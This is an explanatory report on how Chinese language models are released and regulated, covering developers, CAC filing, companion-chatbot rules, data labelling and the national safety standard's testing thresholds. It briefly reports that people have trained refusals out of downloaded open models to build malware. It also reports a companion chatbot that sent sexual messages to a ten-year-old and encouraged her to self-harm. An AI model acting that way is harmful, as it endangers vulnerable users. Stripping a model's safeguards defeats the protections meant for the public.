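# Responsible release of Chinese language models: developer obligations, testing, incident reporting and the pressure to ship

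## Who builds Chinese language models and who oversees them

Large language models power chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, tools that carry out tasks for users. Chinese companies build some of the most widely used models and often let anyone download the finished model, which the leading American companies seldom do with their best models. Releasing a model responsibly means finding out beforehand what harm it could help cause, deciding who gets access and in what form, and dealing with problems afterwards. In China, those decisions fall to a dozen or so companies that compete hard on price and speed, and to several public bodies with overlapping duties.

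### What a developer releases

A language model predicts text. Its developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of writing and computer code and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it can continue a passage plausibly. Alibaba's newest flagship model has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, but uses only 71 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of one).

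At that stage the model can complete a passage but has no settled way of answering a question. In post-training, the developer trains it further on sample answers, ratings of its own answers and tasks with checkable results, until it behaves like an assistant that follows instructions. The model also learns to refuse requests, such as to write working malware, mostly in post-training. Further training can remove these refusals. People have already downloaded open models, trained the restrictions out of them and used the result to make viruses and hacking tools, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a Russian newspaper report.

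Most people use a model that stays on its developer's servers. They type into an app or a website, or they use software that reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to the developer's servers and get a reply. Developers charge for API use by the token. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for its flagship model, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

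*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone may download, use and modify free of charge. This is less than full open source, since developers rarely publish their training data and code as well. A licence still sets the terms, and Chinese licences have loosened. DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the permissive MIT licence. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity, so mostly companies and cloud providers run them.

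### The developers

Four of the main developers are large technology companies that had customers, data centres and other sources of income before they built language models.

Alibaba is an e-commerce group and major cloud provider, and its Qwen models bring customers to its cloud. It launched its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights, but promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models. Earlier in 2026, by Webster's account, it offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. Alibaba also designs chips, and its chief executive said in November that a subsidiary's chips were already training the next Qwen generation, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

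ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. It sells its Doubao models through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, which introduced the flagship Doubao 2.1 Pro in June 2026. Volcano Engine's president said then that Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to 张's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线*. Seed, the research team that develops the models, reports directly to ByteDance's chief executive and its founder. Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, conceded in December that the company still trails the frontier labs by a fairly wide margin, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*. ByteDance published the weights of one model, Seed-OSS, in 2025 but keeps its flagship closed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that he saw no benefit in keeping a flagship closed, according to AiF.

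Tencent, which owns WeChat and a large games business, released Hy4 on 4 November 2026. The model runs on Tencent Cloud and in the company's own products, including the chatbot Yuanbao. Tencent promised to publish the weights soon, along with a system card (a document that sets out a model's abilities and safety tests), according to IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布*. Lianhe Zaobao judged in *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型Hy4* that Tencent had fallen behind both its big rivals and the startups in language models. Baidu, best known for its search engine, was for years the most vocal advocate of closed models in China, until it released its ERNIE 4.5 models openly in June 2025. It released its newest base model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, on 11 November 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 25 November, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度發布最新基礎模型文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026).

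The startups depend on their models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan; by October it had raised about 100 billion more, according to OhmyNews. In September it presented its current model, V4.1-Flash, as the smallest of a new family, but DeepSeek (2026) reported better benchmark results for it than for the larger V4-Pro. A V4.1-Pro is still to come. DeepSeek's release list shows five model releases between late April and mid-October 2026, the last an update of V4.1-Flash five weeks after the original.

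Moonshot makes the Kimi models, of which K3.1 Pro is the latest. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series, now at version 5.3. MiniMax (the M series) and StepFun (the Step series) belong to the same wave of startups, known in Chinese technology circles as "tigers". All four publish open weights. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so a competitor's launch can immediately lower their share prices. In September, DeepSeek priced V4.1-Flash so low that the shares of MiniMax, Z.ai and even Alibaba plummeted, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

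Which of these companies matters most depends on the measure. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash ranked first in the second week of November, with 59.2 trillion tokens, on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers around the world reach many companies' models. Five months earlier, ByteDance had claimed three times that volume per day. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenRouter carries only part of DeepSeek's traffic, but they show how easily a foreign observer can overlook the model that Chinese users encounter most often. Webster writes that the usual estimate in Silicon Valley puts the leading open Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones in ability.

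### The public bodies and the evaluators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services for the public. When China published its national AI plan in 2017, the science ministry took the lead and the CAC, an internet content regulator, had a marginal role. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the CAC's rise to 2020 to 2022, when recommendation algorithms were choosing news and entertainment for hundreds of millions of people and the Communist Party wanted influence over those choices. The CAC wrote rules for these algorithms and then for deepfakes, and built a register of algorithms in the process. It later adapted the register for generative AI, and companies now submit public services to the CAC before launch, a procedure called filing.

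The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for telecommunications and industrial policy, so its work on AI tends to focus on building the industry and getting factories and offices to use the technology. The commerce ministry administers China's controls on technology exports. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, writes the technical standards and frameworks that turn the CAC's general requirements into testable ones. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, collects reports of network security incidents, coordinates the response and issues warnings.

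The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that also tests AI models. It hosts the AI Industry Alliance, where companies agree on voluntary commitments and shared test methods. CAICT cannot forbid a launch. Its influence comes from its closeness to the ministry and from companies wanting to show results from a recognised tester.

China has no close equivalent of the British AI Security Institute, a state body that tests the most advanced models for catastrophic risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, existed chiefly to represent China in international discussions and did no testing of its own, although it presents itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart. Several of its member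 institutions, including CAICT, do test models, though the quality of their tests is sometimes hard to judge from outside.

Concordia AI and Fangcun AI evaluate models from outside the government and cannot compel developers to do anything. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, assesses Chinese and foreign models for severe risks and publishes comparisons. Fangcun AI evaluates the safety of models that other companies built.

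### *Anquan*, and development alongside security

Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. English translators have to pick one, usually "security", which can mislead readers. An *anquan* assessment may concern software vulnerabilities, politically forbidden content, or whether a model will help with a weapon. Singer and colleagues describe testing at CAICT and its fellow institutes that ranged from answers China considers damaging to its national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model passed its *anquan* tests when nobody has checked it for the dangers a foreign reader has in mind.

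The official principle governing Chinese AI policy also refers to security. Webster quotes it from the main generative AI regulation, under which the state is to maintain "equal emphasis on development and security", and traces it to a 2014 declaration by Xi Jinping that each is a condition of the other. Xi returned to the principle at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He encouraged open source, then called for "security and controllability", and closed by urging his audience to guard against loss of control. Many listeners heard only the encouragement of open source and concluded that Beijing had decided in favour of openness. Webster interprets the speech as showing a sincere attachment to both aims, with the balance between them still undecided.

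In Singer and Sheehan's history, Chinese leaders loosen the rules when they believe the country lags in technology and tighten them when they feel strong. Their best example is the generative AI regulation. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese developers were, the CAC still proposed a draft that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output, which no company could do. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final Interim Measures of July 2023 were softer. The years since then fit the pattern less well. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 restored official confidence, which should have led to tighter control, but companies kept releasing open models. Singer and Sheehan's explanation is that the economy stayed weak and leaders still needed growth.

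On either account, the principle gives developers little help in deciding whether to release a model, because it sets no level of risk above which a model should be withheld. Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only when risks that can't be mitigated outweigh the benefits to China's economy and reputation.

### A service and a model are different objects

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Whoever runs such a service, through an app, a website or an API, is the service provider and carries the duties, even if another company built the model. Since 12 November 2026, ByteDance's office assistant, Doubao Work, has let users choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in place of ByteDance's own models, according to IT之家's *豆包工作接入 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash、Kimi K3.1 Pro 等第三方模型*. ByteDance is still the service provider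 when a user chooses one of these competitors' models.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the control that a provider has over a model it runs for customers. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September it would send every API request for V4-Pro to the newer V4.1-Flash, so its customers would get the replacement without doing anything. But DeepSeek had also released V4's weights openly. Anyone who had downloaded them could keep running them, and DeepSeek could not correct or withdraw those copies. A provider can also screen what users type, block an answer before it appears, watch for abuse and close accounts. A downloaded copy comes with the refusals and political limits that its developer trained into it, but the new owner can remove them.

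Under DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model on the website or through the API does not authorise publication of its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The company also plans to test any model it might publish with the service's protective filters switched off, because downloaded copies would run without them.

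China's rules for services also cover how a company chooses its training data and conducts its post-training, as Webster notes, so a developer that wants one model for both its Chinese chatbot and its public download will build much of the required behaviour into the weights. The government could also stop a company from publishing weights, either by law or informally. Webster infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not find the risk of those models unacceptable. Once the weights are published, though, a company in another country can run the model on its own servers for its own customers without being subject to the Interim Measures.

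## Finding out which rules apply and filing a service

A developer that wants to launch a model in China first has to work out which rules cover it, because no single AI law contains them all. The CAC and other ministries have regulated one use after another: recommendation algorithms in March 2022, synthetic media in January 2023, generative AI services in August 2023, labels for AI content in September 2025, and ethics review and emotional companions in 2026. One chatbot can fall under most of these at once. The developer needs to check the Interim Measures on generative AI first, because they determine whether it must go to the regulator before launch.

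### Whom the Interim Measures cover

Article 2 of the Measures covers services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A foreign company's service is covered if it reaches mainland users, and the CAC can have it blocked. The article exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model, use it to write its own software and sell it to customers abroad without falling under the Measures. The Measures do not define "the public", so it is arguable whether they cover a service sold only to other businesses.

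Providers' duties begin well before launch. They must train on data from lawful sources, protect what users type, run a complaints channel and keep forbidden content, such as pornography and incitement to subversion, out of the output. When a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

Article 17 places heavier obligations on providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", who must carry out a security assessment and go through filing. The CAC took the phrase from its 2018 rules for online platforms. Those rules list forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short video and live streaming, then add any service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could move people to take part in particular activities. A chatbot that answers one person in private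 doesn't fit this description neatly, since nobody else sees the exchange. But it may give millions of people the same account of an event, and the broad final category lets the CAC include it. The rules set no minimum number of users.

In practice, companies file any general chatbot they offer to the public. Filings now also cover assistants that run on the phone itself. The CAC announced the first three, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, in September 2026 (經濟通, *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機*, 2026).

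### What the Measures leave out when a developer publishes weights

The phone filings show that a model can run entirely on the user's device and still need filing, as long as a company offers it to the mainland public as a product. A developer that posts weights on a download site offers the public a file of parameters, which generates nothing until somebody runs it. Read literally, Article 2 does not cover this, so a developer that published weights and ran no service in mainland China would not have to submit an assessment or a filing to the CAC.

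Most of the large developers run an app or an API in China, so the regulator sees their models, but only as part of a service with its filters on. The Measures do not require a second assessment of the model without those filters.

The Measures apply to anyone who downloads the weights and uses them to serve the mainland public. They do not cover a firm that runs the model for its own staff or a person who runs it at home. This gap matters fairly little for political content, because a private copy has no mass audience. It matters much more for malware, because a user needs only one private copy to write it.

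The synthetic-media rules of January 2023 extend filing duties slightly further up the supply chain. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that they require algorithm filing from both the provider of a synthetic-media service with public opinion properties and the "technical supporter" behind it. A developer whose API powers another company's voice or video product can therefore have its own filing duty. The definition of a technical supporter does not mention published weights, so it is unclear whether a developer becomes one when a stranger downloads its model and builds a product on it.

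### How the 2023 draft became weaker

The exemption for research was one of several concessions that the CAC made between its draft of April 2023 and the final text of July. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion among China specialists hosted by Stanford University, calls the revision significant. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
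| Research and in-house use | No exemption | Exempt if not offered to the mainland public |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve the data on those points |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Assessment before launch | Every public service | Services with public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization |
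| After forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Correct the model and report; no deadline |
| Users' real identity | Provider must check it | Requirement dropped from the Measures |

On training data and accuracy, the final wording asks for effort, which a company can document.

Singer and Sheehan describe two influences on the changes, objections to the draft and official worry about lagging behind. A third, harder to isolate, was the involvement of other agencies. The CAC published the draft alone but issued the final text with six other bodies, including the national planning agency and the ministries for science and industry, whose job is to promote the technology. The final text kept the ban on politically forbidden content and the instruction to uphold "core socialist values", but gave companies relief from technically impossible demands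 and from checks on products the public would never see.

### Filing, step by step

A provider files through the CAC's office in its own province. It submits an application form describing the model and the intended service, along with a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The assessment report takes the most work. The provider, or a testing firm it hires, checks the training data, the model's answers and its refusals against the national safety standard, which sets the sample sizes and pass marks.

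The provincial office then reviews the documents and tests the service using access that the company provides. If it finds faults, the company corrects them and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review and testing, issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list. A public chatbot cannot lawfully launch without the number, so in practice filing works as a licence, although the Chinese term, *bei'an* (备案), suggests that a company merely notifies the authorities.

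Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that filings there took two months on average after it introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in the country. The city promotes its filing speed, so it is not a neutral source, and the average does not show how long difficult cases took.

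Two months is still a long time for companies that update their models every few weeks. They apparently do not make a new filing for each version. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026, although DeepSeek alone launched V4.1-Flash and then updated it in that period. Some of the new filings may cover new versions. If not, developers are releasing updates under their existing filing numbers, which would mean that the regulator usually tests a company's models before its first launch but not before later releases.

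An app or function that directly calls a filed model through an API "or other means" can use registration, which is simpler than filing. The CAC's local office handles registration without a second review in Beijing. A company that downloads open weights and trains them further for its own chatbot is doing more than calling a filed model, so it should expect to file.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435. New filings outnumbered new registrations by 446 to 330 in 2025, but registrations led by 520 to 497 in the first ten months of 2026, and by 224 to 133 in September and October alone, so a growing share of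 the growth comes from companies that build on another company's model.

The Ministry of Public Security's network security bureau inspected filed and registered services during 2026 and published its findings on 6 December. According to Lianhe Zaobao, it found that many companies using another developer's filed model still assume that the developer is responsible for compliance. The bureau said these companies must register and assess their own services. It added that filing is a market-entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

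It also found that more than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with where their training data came from or how they labelled or used it, even though all of them had already been through filing or registration. Leading model makers left the vetting and training of their outsourced data labellers entirely to the contractors and did not supervise it. A company can therefore submit sound labelling rules without knowing whether anyone follows them. More than 200 services also lacked paperwork under the multi-level protection scheme, an older cybersecurity regime that grades computer systems by importance and applies alongside the AI rules.

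After launch, the provider must tell users which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and number, in a prominent place or on the product page. Users can look up the number in the CAC's lists to see who filed the service and where. The lists do not include test results.

### Labels and ethics review

Labelling rules apply to nearly every generative product. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content in two ways, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. An explicit label, such as a watermark or a line of text, tells people that AI made the content. An implicit label sits in the file's metadata, where software can read it. Implicit labels only help if platforms recognise one another's, and in Shanghai more than 30 companies have joined an alliance to test that. The provider's software normally adds both labels after the model has answered,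 so a downloaded model will not label its output unless the new operator builds that function.

Ethics review starts earlier, at the research stage. MIIT and nine other bodies issued the ethics review measures. The law firm 汉坤 (Han Kun, 2026) says they were published and took effect on 2 April 2026. Latham & Watkins dates them to 20 March, perhaps because the bodies signed them that day.

Under the measures, universities, research institutes and companies whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up a committee that reviews projects before they go ahead. The draft asked for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the ministries deleted that phrase, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. An institution can hire an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects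 need a further review by experts, and the centre that did the first review may not do the second.

According to Mondaq's summary, the projects the draft listed for expert review included systems that merge humans and machines, systems that steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems. An agent that acts without supervision could fall into the last category, depending on how reviewers interpret "highly autonomous".

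These measures apply to research and development, so they cover a developer that publishes weights without running a service. They are among the few Chinese rules that apply to developers for making a model rather than for offering a service. It is unclear how much they constrain developers, because the committee belongs to the company whose project it reviews, and many details depend on standards that CAICT and another state institute plan to write. CAICT has also said it may open its own review centre.

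### Emotional companions as a worked example

A single feature can affect which rules apply, as with the rules on "anthropomorphic interaction services", in force since 15 July 2026. Chinese apps had let users invent a character in a few lines of text and talk to it for months. Popular characters included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

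National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026) describes a June 2025 report about a chat app whose character sent sexual messages to a girl who had said she was ten, and encouraged her to cut her wrists. The same month, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a role-play app, over vulgar content from its characters.

The CAC published the draft *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025) on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Article 2 covered any product that simulated human personality and interacted emotionally with people through text, images, audio or video, so a cheerful customer-service bot might have qualified. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft excluded in-house use and products for overseas users, as the Interim Measures do.

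The CAC and four other agencies issued the final text on 10 April. It covers only "continuous" emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve such interaction.

AI Safety in China compared the two versions and found another important concession. The draft had required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks about suicide. An app with hundreds of millions of users would have needed a large staff on call day and night. The final Article 13 calls for "necessary intervention measures" and for contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC also added childcare and support for people with special needs to the uses it encourages, which already included cultural work and care of the elderly.

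By contrast, the agencies tightened the draft's rules for children. They banned providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or any similar intimate relationship. A child under 14 needs a parent's or guardian's consent for any other companion service. The agencies replaced the draft's single "minor mode" with several modes for different ages. They also added a provision prohibiting content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions in them or teach them bad habits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (2026).

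Some duties protect adults as well. Providers must not flatter users excessively, encourage dependence or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. They also must not train models on sensitive conversations.

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion service or adds companion features, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessment and filing before they list a companion app. China Daily reports that the rules also provide for a "sandbox" platform, where companies can try out services under supervision.

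Tencent's Yuanbao removed its customisable characters on 30 June. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao announced in early July that they would remove theirs by the 15th. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* gives an earlier date, 10 July, for Qwen's human-like characters. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, found that users could still open the characters in both apps on the afternoon of 15 July, although Doubao no longer let them create new ones. By evening Doubao's tab had gone.

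The apps called these characters "agents" (智能体), which caused some confusion abroad. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) reports that the companies withdrew chatbots for role-play, language practice and story writing, but kept the software agents that shop, make bookings or automate office work.

Even so, the companies removed more than the rules covered. The collections included tools with no emotional side, which the final text expressly excludes. Southern Metropolis Daily asked Alibaba and Tencent whether those tools would return but got no answer. The rules did not ban companions for adults either, so the word "forces" in The Decoder's headline is too strong.

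Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the withdrawal to compliance costs and uncertain risk in his interview with National Business Daily. He argued that companies preferred to stop the whole feature because nobody can say exactly when a chat becomes continuous emotional interaction. The feature's design added to the cost and uncertainty. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University, in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), identified long-term memory and character settings as the abilities that make users feel they are talking to a real person. Since users wrote the characters, a provider could not know beforehand whether a language tutor would come to act as a user's girlfriend. It would have had to inspect every character and its conversations.

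There is also a commercial explanation. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線* relays an analysis by the financial site Wallstreetcn that companion chats use a lot of computing power and bring in little money, and that the companies would rather serve businesses. Alibaba had begun opening its agent tools to businesses in June, with Luckin Coffee and KFC among the first to test them.

Cost explains less of ByteDance's decision. Its notice directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app where they could keep creating characters, and moving the chats between its own apps would not have solved a cost problem. The move does keep the age checks, assessments and risk of a scandal away from Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users. The notice mentioned only a "product adjustment", so the motive is an inference.

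One of the CAC's 133 filings from September and October is for a companion service. A company with a companion product and the means to supervise it can still register, but the operators of the largest general assistants decided that the feature was not worth keeping in their main apps. Users also lost out. Doubao's users had until 15 October to save their old conversations, and 程 found complaints from people who had paid other apps for companions that the operators then restricted.

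### A general AI law

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains China's first provision on AI in a national statute of this kind. Its one AI article puts no new duty on developers. It commits the state to supporting research, data resources and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also gives ministries a firmer legal basis for future rules.

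The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work towards a comprehensive AI law, but the country still had none as of early November 2026, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Official statements have become more urgent over the year, but no bill has followed. In March the legislature promised in its annual report only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, as 黃 (2026) reported in *【兩會焦點】全國人大：今年將加強人工智能等領域立法研究*. The State Council spoke of accelerating comprehensive legislation in its plan of 11 May, but none of the 14 bills it scheduled for submission to the legislature was an AI law, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In July and on 3 November, the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, again promised to speed up the law.

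Scholars have written their own drafts to fill the gap, but none has official status. Teams at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote one of about 30 pages. Nanjing University released a 13-page draft on 9 April 2026 that leaves the detail to later regulations. Zhejiang University published another in October.

The Nanjing text would ban some uses outright, such as manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and would set separate obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users. Unlike the Interim Measures, it would give developers duties even if they offer no service. Opponents of a single statute argued in state media in April that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Their argument has some support from 2023, when the CAC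 rewrote its draft on generative AI within three months, which is much harder to do with a law.

Wang Ruomeng, the planning agency official who spoke on 3 November, described standards that would cover AI from development to operation. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, Wang promised companies transition periods and sector-by-sector sandboxes, and said developers and operators must be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also said the government would keep encouraging open AI development through 2030. The agency gave no date for a bill, and a developer preparing a release in December 2026 must still follow the separate regulations.

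## Testing a service against the national safety standard

The safety assessment that a provider submits with its filing follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. TC260 oversaw the drafting, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued the standard together with the national standards body. Its official English title is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (SAMR, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in May 2026 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAMR, 2025). The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety".

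The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. But its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports, so a provider that wants a filing number has little reason to test any other way. The main text contains the 5% limit on bad training data and the 90% pass mark for a model's answers. The sample sizes, question banks and limits on refusals are in an appendix that SAMR marks as reference material.

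### Checking the training data

The tester begins with the sources of the training data. A source can be a website's domain, a company that sells data or a ready-made open dataset. Before collecting from it, the provider must check a random sample for 29 kinds of illegal or unhealthy content, including inciting subversion, gender discrimination and invasion of privacy. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of these, the provider may not collect from the source. Otherwise, it collects the data, then samples them and applies the same limit.

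Suppose a provider wants posts from a parenting forum. It reads 1,000 of them and finds slurs, private phone numbers or other listed content in 40, so the forum passes at 4%. The provider then downloads three million posts, reads another 1,000 and finds such content in 62. At 6.2%, it must leave the whole forum out of training, including the clean posts. The second check catches problems the first missed because its sample was unrepresentative or the site later changed. But the standard sets no sample size for either check, and an assessor only has to verify at least 10% of the provider's records, without sampling the forum again.

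A source that passes can still contain a lot of bad material, so the provider must filter all its training data, for example with keyword lists, classifiers (software that sorts content into categories) and human spot checks. People then inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software checks a larger sample of at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. If every source were exactly at the 5% limit, the filters would have to remove about three-fifths of the bad content to reach 98%.

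The provider also needs licences for open datasets, contracts for data it buys and proof of consent from users whose conversations it trains on. It may not copy web pages whose owners have barred automated collection. It must combine any data from outside the mainland with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document the standard builds on, also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The standard no longer has that clause.

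A companion standard, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025), sets more detailed rules for the data. Each type of data must come from at least two sources, and every source must supply at least 1% of its type. Taken literally, the 1% rule permits no more than 100 sources of Chinese text, so no large web crawl could comply if each domain counted as a separate source. A provider can probably avoid the problem by treating a whole crawl as a single open dataset. The 5% limit would then apply to an average across a huge number of sites, so one very bad site would hardly affect it.

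The same companion covers training data generated by other AI models. Developers often train a new model on answers from an existing one, a technique called distillation. A provider that does this must record which company's service produced the answers, which version, and when it obtained them, but it does not have to publish those records.

### Labelling

Post-training depends on examples that people write or rate. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025) governs this labelling. It separates functional labelling, which teaches a model to carry out tasks, from safety labelling, which teaches it to respond safely. Nobody may review their own labels within the same task. At least one reviewer must approve each safety item, and if more than 5% of the safety items fail the check, the organiser must discard the batch. If a spot check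 of functional labels finds any illegal content, the batch is void, but inaccurate labels only need to be redone.

SAMR recommends that labelled data include at least 200 safety items for each of the 31 risks on its list, and that safety items make up at least 3% of all labelled data. The first minimum comes to 6,200 items, so the 3% minimum is higher only for datasets of more than about 207,000 labelled items.

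The specification includes sample answers. When a user asks where to download pirated software, the model should decline, mention copyright law and suggest legal alternatives. When a user asks how to build a perpetual-motion machine, the model should explain why physics rules it out. The bad sample answer instead gives a short design plan and ends with a wish for the user's success. SAMR also marks down an answer that advises a user planning a trip to Beijing to go to Nanjing instead.

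Good labels need careful labellers, but the rules on labellers have loosened. In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to give annotators enough time for each task. Neither the national standard nor the labelling specification kept that instruction. The police inspections of 2026 suggest that some leading developers also neglect the remaining rules by leaving contractors to manage their labellers.

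### The 31 risks and the question banks

An answer fails if it contains any of 31 risks, which the standard sorts into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 | 100 |
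| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 | None |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 20 | None |

The provider builds its own test materials. Its keyword library must contain at least 10,000 terms and be updated weekly. The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500 terms, so the provider chooses the other 7,500. It also trains or obtains classifiers that recognise all 31 risks.

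The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, and the provider must update it every month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20, for a minimum of 1,130. The provider decides how to allocate the remaining 870 or more. The bank must cover every language and medium the service supports, but the 2,000 minimum does not rise when a service supports more of them. A service that produces text and images in both Chinese and English could meet it with 500 questions for each combination.

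Two smaller question banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other has at least 500 questions that it should answer.

### A worked test

For example, a provider might have a bank of 2,000 questions. The assessor draws 1,000 at random, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. The model passes this check if no more than 100 answers contain a listed risk, which is a qualified rate of at least 90%. The assessor also draws a sample of 1,000 for software to judge with keywords and classifiers, and the model needs 90% there too.

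SAMR defines the tested content as what the model itself produces, before any other processing, so a provider can't meet the 90% mark by deleting a model's bad answers before users see them. The recommended standard provides the unfiltered test that the Interim Measures lack, which is especially useful for a model whose weights will be public.

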